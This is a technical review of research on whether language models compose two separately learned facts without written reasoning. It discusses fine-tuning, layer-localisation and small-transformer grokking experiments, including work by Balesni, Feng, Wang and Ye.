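Fine-tuning might have stored Hay's birthplace in layers below those that identify Russ's spouse, in which case the second lookup would come too early. To rule this out, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 the two kinds of fact in stages and updated only layers 12 to 24 for the second kind, so that those facts would be stored above the first kind. The test loss fell slightly but stayed close to chance. The staged training also made the model worse at recalling single facts and at answering with written reasoning.

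Their other attempt gave the model a second training objective, which rewarded it for representing the bridge entity internally:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}} + c\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{aux}}$$

The first term is the usual loss for predicting text, and *c* sets the weight of the second. One version of the second term rewarded an internal vector that the logit lens decodes as "Hay". The other rewarded similarity to the vector that represents "Hay" as an input token. Neither version raised two-hop accuracy.

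We can learn little from these results about whether the second hop reuses ordinary single-fact recall, although they look like evidence against it. The added loss reached zero on the training questions but stayed near chance on the held-out ones, so the model never learned to resolve bridge entities it hadn't practised on, and it can't begin the second hop without resolving them.

### When the facts meet, or one is old

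The same Llama model did combine invented facts when the two always appeared together, in order, in one training document. Adding other details about the couple between the two facts did little harm. With facts about three other triplets in between, accuracy fell but stayed above chance. With ten, it dropped to chance, although the loss was still better than random.

This success probably doesn't involve a second lookup. Balesni and colleagues point out that when "Russ", "Hay" and "Showing" appear in one document, "Russ" directly predicts "Showing". The model can then learn a direct association between the two, which it can't do from separate documents.

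Llama 3 also had some success without fine-tuning when the prompt contained the two facts mixed in with facts from ten other triplets. In that case, the attention heads can read both facts from the prompt, so the MLP layers don't have to retrieve either.

Balesni and colleagues suspect that co-occurrence also explains much of what larger models do with real facts. Without written reasoning, Llama 3.1 405B Instruct scored 0% in about half of the question categories in Biran and colleagues' dataset, even though the researchers counted only questions where it knew both facts. A general ability to combine facts would produce more even scores across categories. But they did not check which facts appear together in pretraining text, and some categories may just be harder.

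Their most informative experiment kept the second fact real. They wrote 17 small datasets of about 20 facts each, linking fictional people to real entities. One dataset includes "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", and they tested the model on when that language was released or who created it. Llama 3 8B recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the real ones, and answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions without written reasoning. The model could not have used a shortcut from an invented person to Scala's creator, so it must have composed the facts.

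Balesni and colleagues conclude that models can compose separately learned facts if one of them comes from pretraining. However, their invented fact was always the first hop, so the result shows that a second hop can use knowledge from pretraining, but not that a newly taught fact can serve as one.

### An output where the lookup needs an input

Balesni and colleagues speculate that the failures occur because the model represents a name differently as an output and as an input. When the model learns "Russ's spouse is Hay", Hay is an output, and training favours any internal vector that makes the word "Hay" likely. When it learns "Hay was born in Showing", Hay is an input that passes through the lower layers before the model predicts the city. In a latent two-hop question, the first lookup produces Hay in the output form, but the second fact may be retrievable only from the input form. Writing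 the name out converts it to the input form, which would explain why written reasoning works.

This is essentially the key mismatch that seems to make knowledge editing fail, along with a cause for it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* takes the related view that upper layers trained on single facts mostly learn to map those facts to outputs.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* tests this more directly. On its 213 questions with an edited first hop, it measured the distance between the vector at the end of the description and the model's own representation of the new bridge entity. At layer 24 of Qwen2.5 7B, the relative squared distance was 0.70 before the edit and 0.79 after ordinary fine-tuning, so learning to state the new fact did not bring the vector closer.

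The study then repeated its insertion experiment on the edited models. Accuracy rose from 0.21–0.28 to about 0.55 in Qwen2.5, and reached 0.35–0.51 in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. Inserting the old entity or an unrelated one gave an accuracy of at most 0.20. The second hop therefore worked, and only a suitable input had been missing.

This partly supports the conjecture. The models often answered with the bridge entity itself, as we would expect if they had learned it as a word to output. But at layer 24 the vector was still closer to the old entity than to the new one in 62% of the questions. Much of the failure may therefore come from the old first hop still running, and Russ has no previous spouse. When the study retested the two added objectives, neither improved composition over plain fine-tuning, and rewarding similarity to the input token did worse in all three models.

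The Scala example is a problem for any strict version of the conjecture. The model learned Scala as an output too, when it memorised Nadia's favourite language, yet it could still look up facts about Scala in some cases. An entity in output form must therefore be at least partly readable, perhaps because the model already saw that entity as both input and output in pretraining.

### Teaching the mayor of Tokyo

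Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, fine-tuned OLMo 7B, an open model with 32 layers, on two sets of invented facts about 20 people and 20 cities. To test new facts as first hops, they taught the model that John Doe lives in Tokyo and asked which language people speak in the city he is from. To test new facts as second hops, they taught it that the mayor of Tokyo is John Doe and asked for the mayor of the city that contains Senso-ji temple, whose location the model already knew.

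The metric is the correct answer's rank by probability among 20 possible answers, counting from 0, so a random ranking averages 9.5. After fine-tuning, the average rank on two-hop questions was 0.00 when the new fact was the first hop and 1.80 when it was the second. The fine-tuning included no two-hop examples, so a fact taught on its own can work as a second hop, though less reliably than as a first.

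The second result may look stronger than it is because the 20 cities lie in 20 different countries, so a model that recognised the temple only as Japanese could still pick the right mayor. The training sentence and the test question also begin with the same words and end in "is", which probably makes it easier for the same weights to respond to both.

Feng and colleagues describe the process using three kinds of component, each an MLP layer or an attention head at a given token. Informative components store the new fact in their changed weights. Upstream components process the prompt into an input that the informative components respond to, and downstream components turn what the informative components retrieve into the answer. In the first set, a downstream component would get from Tokyo to Japanese, and in the second, an upstream component would get from the temple to Tokyo.

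To find them, the researchers compared the model before and after fine-tuning. Let *R* be the log probability of the correct answer in the original model. A component *C* has input *z*, output *y* = *f*(*z*, *W*) and weights *W*, and a prime marks the fine-tuned version. The three scores are

$$I_C = R[W_C \leftarrow W'_C] - R$$

$$D_C = R[y_C \leftarrow f_C(z'_C, W_C)] - R$$

$$U_C = \big(R[W_{\mathrm{late}} \leftarrow W'_{\mathrm{late}}] - R[W_{\mathrm{late}} \leftarrow W'_{\mathrm{late}},\, y_C \leftarrow y^{*}_C]\big) - \big(R - R[y_C \leftarrow y^{*}_C]\big)$$

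where an arrow means that the value on its right replaces the one on its left.

The informative score, *I*, measures how much the answer improves when one component is given its fine-tuned weights, like Nief and colleagues' weight swaps. The downstream score, *D*, is computed with the component's old weights but with the input it would receive if the earlier layers had been fine-tuned. The upstream score, *U*, compares how much replacing a component's output with its average, *y*\*, harms the answer when the later layers have their new weights and when they have their old ones. If the harm is greater with the new weights, the component is helping the later layers use the new fact. Computing these scores exactly would take a separate run for each component, so Feng and colleagues approximated them with gradients.

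When the new fact was the first hop, the informative components were mainly lower and middle MLP layers at the tokens of the person's name. The downstream components were MLP layers and attention heads near the top of the network, at the final position. When the new fact was the second hop, the lower MLP layers became the upstream components, and the late MLP layers at the final position became the informative ones. Late attention heads also stored part of the fact.

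The second lookup thus ran in the same region whether the model had known the fact since pretraining or had just learned it. The scores don't show that the lookup used the same neurons in both cases.

### Which layers have to learn the fact?

Since the scores are approximations, Feng and colleagues also intervened on training. They froze either the first 24 layers or the last 8 while the model learned the facts. In another version, they trained all layers, then reset one of these groups to its original weights. The table gives the average rank of the correct answer, where 0 is best.

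| Layers that keep the new training | New first hop: direct | New first hop: two-hop | New second hop: direct | New second hop: two-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| Last 8, first 24 frozen | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| First 24, last 8 frozen | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| Last 8, first 24 reset afterwards | 5.10 | 8.40 | 0.95 | 1.85 |
| First 24, last 8 reset afterwards | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 6.30 |
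| None | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

The first 24 layers and the last 8 can each learn the facts well enough to answer direct questions perfectly. But a fact learned only by the first 24 layers works as a first hop and mostly fails as a second, while the opposite holds for a fact learned only by the last 8. Confining the mayor facts to the last 8 layers even improved the two-hop rank from 1.80 to 0.50, perhaps because the lower layers could no longer do part of the learning.

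The reset experiments are closer to ordinary fine-tuning. After all layers had learned who the mayors were, removing what the last 8 had learned barely affected direct questions (0.10) but ruined the second hop (6.30). Removing what the first 24 had learned left the second hop unchanged (1.85) and damaged direct recall only modestly (0.95). So direct training on a single fact had stored it in both the lower and upper layers. Direct recall can use either copy, while the second hop depends mostly on the upper one.

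The upper store is therefore one of the deep routes that are neither purely a second copy nor purely a shared component. Feng and colleagues recommend editing a fact at every depth because the second hop depends on the upper store.

The lower layers may still contribute a little to the second hop, since 6.60 is better than the 9.50 of an untrained model. As with "Imagine", some of the lookup could happen at the end of the description.

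The effects depend on the model and the training settings. OLMo learned the facts as well at a learning rate of 0.00001 as at 0.000003, but its ranks on two-hop questions were clearly worse at the higher rate. Feng and colleagues focused on the rates that worked most reliably. Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B could also use the new facts, but they were more sensitive to the settings, and they did worse with a new second hop than with a new first hop.

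### Why Hay fails and Tokyo works

Set side by side, the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

| Experiment | First fact | Bridge entity | Second fact | Two-hop result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balesni and colleagues, invented triplets | New | New | New | Chance |
| Balesni and colleagues, real second fact | New | Familiar | Known | About 20% correct |
| Feng and colleagues, where John Doe lives | New | Familiar | Known | Average rank 0.00 |
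| Feng and colleagues, mayor of Tokyo | Known | Familiar | New | Average rank 1.80 |

Composition works whenever the bridge entity is familiar and one of the facts comes from pretraining. Neither paper combines two new facts around a familiar entity, so we can't tell which of the two conditions matters. Feng and colleagues' materials could be used to test this by teaching a model that John Doe lives in Tokyo and that Jane Roe is Tokyo's mayor, then asking it to name the mayor of John Doe's city.

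Differences in measurement probably don't explain the contrast, since a model whose loss is no better than chance is unlikely to have a good average rank. Learning rates are a more plausible explanation, given how much they mattered in OLMo. But in preliminary experiments, Balesni and colleagues found that neither the learning rate, the number of passes over the data nor the use of paraphrases explained why invented triplets failed when Scala succeeded.

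The layer results weaken one of their negative findings. In the staged experiment, training on the second facts could change only layers 12 to 24 of a 32-layer model. That excludes nearly all of the last 8 layers, where OLMo's second hop needed the facts. If Llama 3 is similar, the intervention put the facts in the right order but in the wrong layers. This can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning all the layers also failed.

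Familiarity with the bridge entity seems more important. Feng and colleagues propose that a model learns to use stored facts in composition when it trains on text that states an implication of a fact it has already stored. It can reduce its loss on that text either by memorising the implication or by learning to derive it from the stored fact. Pretraining data contains many such texts that mention Tokyo.

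Feng and colleagues tested the idea with invented relations. They trained OLMo on facts such as "John Doe dax Tokyo" and their implications, such as "John Doe wug the tiger", for 80 people. Each of 20 cities had its own animal. They then taught the model where 20 new people "dax" and checked whether it could infer their animals. It did well if the facts had come before the implications or been mixed in with them in the earlier training, and much worse if all the implications had come first. The effect was weaker in the other three models, and in some settings the order made little difference.

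They also isolated the weight changes from the phase in which the model learned the implications, and added them to a copy that had learned different cities for the same people. The average rank of the animals that matched these new cities improved from 9.13 to 1.13. In a control, where the added weights came from a model that had learned the implications without the facts, the average rank was 8.38. The transferred weights must have held a usable link from city to animal, although no training sentence had stated it directly. A second hop can therefore arise from composed examples alone, without any single-fact recall to reuse. The experiment does not show whether the model could also name Tokyo's animal when asked directly.

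On this account, Balesni and colleagues' 450 worked examples should have taught their models to compose. But Feng and colleagues' new people lived in the same 20 cities as the training people, so the model had already practised the step from each city to its animal. In Balesni and colleagues' invented triplets, each bridge entity belonged to only one triplet, so the model had practised composition with other people's spouses but never with Hay. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found the same limit in small models trained from scratch. For people the models had never seen in a composed context, two-hop accuracy stayed at chance even when the models recalled 97% of the single facts about them.

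## What do small transformers trained from scratch learn about the second hop?

Researchers who train a small model from scratch on invented facts can decide whether a given fact ever appears as a second hop. Karmim and colleagues wrote all their training data, so they could separate the people who had appeared in a composed context from those who had not. Nobody can do this for John Lennon in a large pretrained model, because its training text states his marriage directly and probably also contains sentences about the singer of "Imagine" and his wife, in proportions nobody has measured. If direct questions and second hops share components, a fact that appears only in direct form should still work as a second hop.

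### A fact the upper layers have no reason to store

Much of this work follows the design in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024). In the paper's main setting, there are 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, for a total of 40,000 facts. Each fact links its entity to a random entity through one of 200 relations. Every entity and relation is a single token, so the running example would be the three-token query "Imagine", "performer", "spouse", in which "performer" is the end of the description and "spouse" is the final position. Because the links are random, the model can't guess an answer from what is plausible.

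Wang and colleagues trained an 8-layer GPT-2-style transformer on all 40,000 facts as direct questions. They also trained it on two-hop queries drawn from only 95% of the facts (the practised facts). The other 5% (the isolated facts) appeared only as direct questions.

After about 14,000 steps, the model had fitted its training data but correctly answered at most 9.2% of new two-hop queries made from practised facts. With about 50 times as much training, its accuracy on these queries approached 100%, a delayed generalization known as grokking. On queries made from isolated facts, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

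To see how the model composed practised facts, Wang and colleagues swapped individual activations for ones from runs on slightly different queries and recorded how often the answer changed. They found that layer 5 divides the two hops. In the running example, the layers up to 5 would look up the performer of "Imagine" and represent Lennon at the "performer" token. Layers 6 to 8 would then use that vector and the relation "spouse" to find Ono. The logit lens could recover the bridge entity at layer 5 even before grokking, but the vector there had little effect on the answer until grokking was under way. Before then, the model probably relied on direct associations for the two-hop queries it had memorized.

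Wang and colleagues explain the change by how much each solution has to store. With 7.2 two-hop training queries per practised fact, a model that memorizes everything needs 313,600 entries: 40,000 for the facts and 273,600 for the two-hop answers. A model that composes needs 40,000 entries in the lower layers and at most 38,000 in the upper layers, which hold a second copy of each fact used as a second hop. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, gradually favours the solution that stores less. With 18 queries per fact, memorizing would take 724,000 entries, while composing would still take at most 78,000. In that setting the model reached 96.7% on new queries before it had finished fitting the training data.

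The same reasoning implies that the model will fail when the second hop is an isolated fact. Isolated facts never appear as second hops in training, which therefore doesn't lead the model to store them in the upper layers. Wang and colleagues checked that layer 5 still represented the bridge entity in these queries, which rules out a missing first hop. The absence of a second copy in the upper layers is still an inference from the model's behavior and from where the second hop runs.

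In a second task, the model compared an attribute of two entities, such as their ages, which also requires two facts. It generalized to isolated facts, again after grokking. The two lookups run in parallel in the lower layers, each at its own entity's token, so neither depends on the other's result. Single-fact training was therefore enough when the task used the fact at the depth where direct questions had stored it. This makes it unlikely that isolated facts are just poorly learned.

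### Practice as a second hop

Wang and colleagues' isolated queries used isolated facts for both hops. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, also tested mixed queries, which identify the hop that causes the failure. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* repeated this test on a graph of the same size with 3.5 million training steps, and the accuracies in the table come from that run.

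| First-hop fact | Second-hop fact | Accuracy on new queries |
|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | Over 80%, reached later in training |
| Practised | Isolated | Near zero |
| Isolated | Isolated | Near zero |

Ye and colleagues then removed some facts from only the second-hop position in the training data. In the running example, the training data might include the Lennon–Ono marriage as a direct question and as the first hop of "Lennon, spouse, birthplace", but never as a second hop. The model consistently failed on new queries that used such a fact as the second hop, while its accuracy on other queries did not change. It also learned to use a fact as a second hop sooner when the fact appeared in that position more often during training. We would expect this if the upper layers hold a second copy of the facts, since the model would have to learn each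 entry there separately.

A direct association would fail in the same way, but a patching experiment makes that explanation unlikely. Ye and colleagues took the vector at the first relation of one query and inserted it at the same place in a query with a different second relation. When they did this in the middle layers, the model often applied the second query's second relation to the inserted entity. For example, if the vector for Lennon replaced another artist's vector in a query about birthplaces, the model would answer Liverpool.

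The first hop transfers so well because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vector at "performer" is identical in the direct question "Imagine, performer" and in "Imagine, performer, spouse". Ye and colleagues call the success with isolated first hops "illusory", because it comes from this overlap rather than from learning to use isolated facts in composition. I would still call it reuse, since the same weights do the same computation in both queries. However, the model failed when 50% or 30% of the facts were practised instead of 80%, and when the researchers removed the direct questions about practised facts.

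The overlap also depends on word order. In English it holds for "Imagine's performer's spouse", but in "the spouse of the performer of Imagine" the requested relation comes before "Imagine" and can change the vector there. Results from these symbolic models may therefore overstate how easily the first hop reuses direct recall in phrases like the second.

Ye and colleagues also found that the logit lens is a poor guide to whether a model can use a representation. Before the model could compose any facts, the lens recovered the bridge entity from 92.1% of vectors produced by practised facts. Later, when the model could compose practised facts but not yet use isolated ones as first hops, the lens recovered 81.3% of the bridge entities that came from isolated facts. Successful composition coincided more closely with the vectors for one entity becoming similar to each other, whichever fact had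 produced them. This suggests caution about the Patchscopes detections in large models, because recovering "John Lennon" from a vector shows that the vector encodes him, but the layers above may still be unable to look up his wife from it.

### Counting the copies in bits

If models store facts twice, they should need more parameters to learn two-hop questions. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) tested this in Llama-style models with 250,000 to 15 million parameters. The models learned about fictional people, each with 17 randomly assigned relations to other people, such as "mother" and "boss", and four properties, such as birth city. The paper builds on Allen-Zhu and Li's earlier finding that fully trained transformers can store about 2 bits of factual information per parameter.

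The information in the data depends on how many times the model has to store each fact. For *N* people, Johnston and colleagues' formulas come to

$$E_c = N\log_2 N_0 + c\,N\sum_{a}\log_2 |V_a|$$

where *N*₀ is the number of possible names (400 billion), *V*ₐ is the set of possible answers to question *a*, and *c* is 1 for one copy of each fact and 2 for two copies. If the model memorizes every two-hop answer separately, *c* is the number of relations, 17.

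Suppose there are 1,000 people, and we count only their relations. Specifying a name takes log₂(400 billion) ≈ 38.5 bits. Specifying which of the 1,000 people is the answer to a question takes about 10 bits, so a person's 17 relations take 169.4 bits.

| What the model stores | Bits per person | Bits for 1,000 people | Parameters needed at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each fact once | 207.9 | 208,000 | 104,000 |
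| Each fact twice | 377.3 | 377,000 | 189,000 |
| Every two-hop answer separately | 2,918.6 | 2,919,000 | 1,459,000 |

Johnston and colleagues measured how much information the models had learned by subtracting their remaining error from these totals. Under the two-copy assumption, the amount learned rose close to 2 bits per parameter, then levelled off as models became large enough to store everything. The other two assumptions fitted much worse. With written reasoning, the models learned more than two-copy storage would allow and approached the level expected for one copy. This is a good control because writing out the bridge entity lets the model use the same copy for both hops.

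The estimate is rough, though. The same training setup stored only about 1.6 bits per parameter on direct questions. That lies between the two figures for a two-hop model, which would hold nearly 2 bits if we count each fact twice and a little over 1 bit if we count each fact once. A model can also fall short of its capacity because it learns inefficiently, so a low figure when counting each fact once would not rule out a single copy. Deeper, 12-layer models gave less consistent results. I find the written-reasoning comparison more persuasive than the match with 2 bits.

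Johnston and colleagues' held-out tests are stronger evidence for two copies. They removed particular entities, relations or facts from the first or second hop of the training queries, but kept all the direct questions. Without written reasoning, the models failed on every kind of query that required a removed item in the position it was removed from. They succeeded on new combinations only when each hop had appeared in its position during training.

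They therefore failed on new first hops as well, which conflicts with the symbolic models, where isolated first hops succeeded. In Ye and colleagues' runs, the first hop transferred only after long training with a high share of practised facts, so this transfer may be a less robust result than the failure of the second hop.

The researchers also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to recover the bridge entity from the models' internal vectors. The probes did no better on models that composed than on models that appeared to memorize each answer. The memorizing models were trained on a dataset with four relations instead of 17. They barely learned the direct questions and did not generalize to any new query, although composing would have let them fit the data much better. Johnston and colleagues suggest that these models had filled their limited capacity with two-hop answers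 and could learn the direct facts only by first forgetting some of those answers.

### The same limit in English

Karmim and colleagues tested whether the limit holds in varied English text. They wrote biographies of 100,000 people, each in five paraphrases, covering six attributes such as birthday and employer. They split the people into two groups and gave each person a friend and an enemy from their own group. Only one group appeared in composed pretraining text, such as a statement about a person's friend's birthday. This text either left out the friend's name (implicit) or included it (explicit). Some of the text was in English and some in RDF, a standard notation that writes facts as triplets.

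After pretraining, they fine-tuned the models on questions about some of the exposed people, then tested them on the other exposed people and on the group without composed text. The table gives the proportion of correct answers for some of the formats.

| Model and composed text | Exposed people, two-hop | Unexposed people, two-hop | Unexposed people, direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, explicit English | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
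| GPT-2, implicit English | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| GPT-2, implicit RDF | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| GPT-2, implicit and explicit, both notations | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama-style model, implicit RDF | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The last row gives the clearest comparison because the Llama-style model recalled nearly all the direct facts about the unexposed people and still could not combine them. In the corresponding GPT-2 run, the model had forgotten many of those facts, so its two-hop score on these people would have been low anyway. In tests without composed pretraining text, scaling GPT-2 from 124 million to 774 million parameters made no difference.

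The explicit text alone did not help, even though it showed the model both steps. This fits Balesni and colleagues' finding that models fine-tuned on examples with written reasoning still could not answer without writing the bridge entity.

The study doesn't directly test the second hop, for two reasons. First, unexposed people's facts never appeared in either position of a composed statement, so we can't tell which hop failed. Second, the model may sometimes answer correctly about exposed people without composing facts. It may have seen a composed statement about a person's friend's birthday in pretraining and learned only the answer format from fine-tuning. Karmim and colleagues suspect that the composed text teaches associations with particular people rather than a reusable way of combining facts.

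### What the upper layers do with a direct question

Wang and colleagues' explanation does not cover what the upper layers do when the model answers a direct question. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* argues that these layers mostly turn an already formed answer into an output. In "Lennon, spouse", the lower layers find Ono and represent her at "spouse", and the upper layers only have to produce her token. In "Imagine, performer, spouse", the upper layers receive Lennon at "performer" and have to do the lookup themselves, which direct questions would never have trained them to do.

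They first tested whether the model represents the bridge entity consistently across facts. In a two-hop query whose bridge entity was Lennon, they replaced the layer-5 vector at the first relation with the Lennon vector from a different fact, such as one identifying him as the father of Sean, and checked whether the model still answered correctly. With vectors from practised facts, the success rate rose during training at about the same time as accuracy on new practised queries. With vectors from isolated facts, it rose later, together with accuracy on queries with isolated first hops. Replacing the vector with random noise lowered accuracy, so the model was using it. Late in training, then, bridge representations from isolated facts could often serve as inputs to a practised second hop as well.

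The second test asked how simple the upper layers' job is. For each layer *l*, the researchers fitted a matrix *W* to predict the final vector at the last relation from the vector at the same position in layer *l*:

$$h_r^{(8)} \approx W\,h_r^{(l)}$$

For direct questions, a linear map fitted from layer 5 was nearly perfect on held-out examples. A single linear map can't look up an arbitrary attribute for thousands of entity-relation combinations, so this is good evidence that the lookup was finished by layer 5. For two-hop queries, the fit from layer 5 was much worse, which the researchers take as a sign that the upper layers do something nonlinear.

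But the second comparison can't show that. At layer 5 of a two-hop query, the vector at "spouse" contains little or nothing about Lennon, who is still represented at "performer", so no function of that vector alone, linear or not, could predict "Ono". The poor fit shows that information has yet to arrive from another position, and the fit would be just as poor if the upper layers then handled that information in a simple way. A fairer test would predict the final vector from the vectors at both positions.

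An experiment that blocked attention in three consecutive layers at a time supports the same conclusion about direct questions more cleanly. In direct questions, blocking attention from the last relation to the subject damaged the answer in the lower layers but hardly mattered in layers 6 to 8. In two-hop queries, blocking attention from the second relation to the first barely mattered in the lower layers but reduced accuracy to nearly zero in layers 6 to 8. The two lookups therefore depend on different layers in this model, even when they retrieve the same fact.

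If the upper layers lack only the right training, teaching them isolated facts in the right form should repair the second hop. The researchers collected the layer-5 vectors that represented entities and relations in two-hop training queries. For each isolated fact, they fed the vectors for its subject and relation into layer 6 and trained layers 6 to 8 to give the answer, alternating this with ordinary training. Although the model saw no two-hop query with an isolated fact as the second hop, accuracy on such queries improved substantially after 7,750 additional steps, compared with 3.5 million in the original training. Sharing weights between the two halves of the network also helped.

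One variant fed ordinary input embeddings for entities and relations into the upper four layers throughout training, using all 40,000 facts. Accuracy reached nearly 100% on queries with a practised first hop and an isolated second hop. But it fell from over 80% to around 6% on queries with an isolated first hop and a practised second hop, so the extra training seems to have interfered with the representations those queries needed.

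Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to a missing copy of the fact in the upper layers, whereas on this diagnosis those layers have learned the wrong task. The retraining experiment can't separate these explanations because it gives the upper layers both the fact and practice in looking it up. I doubt the two explanations differ much. The upper layers already look up thousands of practised facts, so they have learned the general task, and an isolated fact fails because they haven't learned to retrieve it from that kind of input. In model-editing terms, the weights would need a new key as well as a value.

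### When one component serves both routes

Transformers can learn to use the same component for direct and indirect inputs. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on addition modulo 59, where the result wraps around to 0 after 58. Some questions gave both numbers, as in 40 + 30 = 11. In others, one or both numbers were variables whose values appeared earlier in the prompt, such as b = 40 followed by b + 30. The model was also tested on sums it had never seen in either form, which made up about 30% of the possible pairs. It reached over 98% accuracy on every type of question.

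The model has one attention head per layer and an MLP only after the second. The first layer copies each variable's name to the position of its assigned number, and copies the names of the variables in the sum to the final position. In the second layer, the final position uses these names to attend to the right numbers. The MLP therefore receives almost the same vector for 40 + 30 as for b + 30 when b is 40. When Exoo and colleagues isolated this last part of the circuit and gave it every pair of numbers directly, it was right 99.94% of the time. The model learned the direct sums first, then learned to send the values of variables to the same MLP.

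This is shared components in the strictest sense, but stored facts lack three features that made it possible.

The first is timing. The researchers removed the first layer's MLP because the task didn't need it, so the only MLP that could do the addition came after the variables had been resolved. In Wang and colleagues' model, the lower layers can look up a direct fact immediately, so nothing in training pushes that lookup into the later layers that handle second hops.

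Second, the indirect number is in its ordinary form because attention copies it from the token "40" in the prompt. A prompt about the performer of "Imagine" contains no Lennon token for attention to copy.

Third, addition is a rule. The MLP's neurons respond periodically to the two numbers, at a fixed frequency, which lets them add pairs that were not in the training data. If a model needed a second copy of addition in another layer, it could learn the rule there from a sample of sums and apply it to the rest. But an upper layer could not work out whom Lennon married from other people's marriages.

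Attention can also fail to follow a chain of facts in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of general text. The question gave three birth years and three statements that one person was born in the same year as another, then asked for a year that required combining them. No model reliably beat the 33.3% expected from guessing. A missing second copy can't explain the failure, because the facts were in the prompt. A circuit like the one in *Assign and Add* may be easy for a small model to learn by practicing the task but still rare in models trained on general text.

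### What carries over to large models

The small models match large ones best in where the second lookup happens. Feng and colleagues found that OLMo depended on its last eight layers when a newly learned fact was the second hop, just as the symbolic models depend on layers 6 to 8. The small models also help explain why LLaMA 3 and Qwen2.5 failed some queries in CaKE's tests even though they represented the bridge entity.

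But the symbolic models' complete failure on isolated second hops does not carry over to OLMo. After learning from plain statements who the mayor of Tokyo was, OLMo could use that fact as a second hop, though not perfectly. Familiarity with the bridge entity can't fully explain this. In the symbolic models, a bridge entity typically has 19 practised facts and one isolated one, and the model can use the 19 as second hops but still fails on the isolated one.

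The length of training may explain the difference. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo briefly, and the new facts ended up in both the lower and upper layers. The small models trained with weight decay for hundreds of thousands or millions of steps, which would tend to remove upper-layer copies that no training query needed. Researchers could check this by testing whether isolated facts briefly work as second hops early in a small model's training. A more direct test would briefly fine-tune a fully trained symbolic model on direct questions about a few new facts, then test those facts as second hops. If the model succeeded, the limit would come from the effect of long training on where the model stores facts.

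OLMo's pretraining also differs in ways that are harder to test. Real facts have regularities, so a model can partly infer a city's mayor from names typical of the country. Real documents also state related facts together. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether facts that occur together in long documents can replace the composed statements their models needed.

The proportion of composed examples is another difference. The symbolic models typically saw 7.2 two-hop queries for every practised fact. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* cites a ratio of about 0.5 for 2WikiMultiHopQA, a dataset of questions based on Wikipedia, and puts the ratio needed for grokking at about 5.4. The paper could test real facts only by extracting a dense part of Wikidata around the 100 best-connected people. Most facts in ordinary text probably appear in composed form far less often, while a few about very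 famous people may appear that way constantly. If so, large models would have usable second hops for only some facts, which could partly explain why Llama 3.1 405B scored zero in about half of Balesni and colleagues' question categories.

Ye and colleagues call their findings "preliminary guidance" for large models. I think they are most useful as a warning about averages. A pretrained model may have a second copy of one fact, a shared late route for another and only a lower-layer copy of a third, depending on how its training text used each fact. We can't determine which case applies to the Lennon–Ono marriage from a success rate over thousands of queries or from a single traced example.

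## What is lost when the second lookup runs late?

If a model stores the Lennon–Ono marriage only in its lower layers, a second lookup that begins above those layers can't retrieve it. The model could then recall both facts separately and still get the two-hop question wrong, an error that models often make. *Layer-Order Inversion* found that LLaMA 3 8B could recall both facts for 1,029 two-hop questions in MQuAKE but answered only 609 of them correctly (59%). GPT-J answered 233 of 531 correctly (44%).

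LLaMA 3 8B answered 41% of the three-hop questions whose facts it knew, and the same share of the four-hop ones. If each extra hop succeeded 59% of the time, it would have answered 35% and 21%. The model therefore probably guesses some answers to the longer questions from their wording, though MQuAKE's four-hop questions may also rely on better-known facts.

Guessing can inflate the two-hop figure too. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of a prompt asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may guess "United States" because it saw that name alongside "Scarlett Johansson" in training, so they excluded questions where the first entity and the answer might have appeared together. *Layer-Order Inversion* reports no such filter, so 59%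 probably overstates how often LLaMA 3 8B composes two facts. The model also dates from 2024, so its score is a poor guide to how much the largest current models lose.

A late start could cause these failures in three ways. Too few layers may remain to finish the lookup. Enough may remain, but the fact may be stored only in lower layers. Or the upper layers may hold the fact but receive the vector for Lennon in a form they don't respond to, or at a token they don't read. Adding layers at the top would help only in the first case. In the second, the lower layers have to run again with Lennon as their input. In the third, the network has to convert the vector or move it.

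### How many layers are left?

Subtracting the layer at which Patchscopes first recovers the bridge entity from the model's total number of layers gives a rough count of the layers left for the second hop. In LLaMA 2 7B, that layer is 8.9 on average at the end of the description, which leaves about 23 of the 32 layers. The table gives the same calculation for the three 32-layer models that Biran and colleagues studied. The wrong answers are to queries where the model could answer each hop separately.

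| Model | Two-hop answer | Layers left after the bridge entity appears at the description | Layers left after it appears at the final position |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | Correct | 23.1 | 16.7 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | Wrong | 22.9 | 15.6 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | Correct | 23.1 | 17.7 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | Wrong | 20.1 | 16.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Correct | 26.6 | 20.6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Wrong | 27.1 | 22.8 |

On the MQuAKE questions that LLaMA 3 8B answered correctly, the figures from *Layer-Order Inversion* leave even more layers available, about 27 at the named entity and 20 at the final position.

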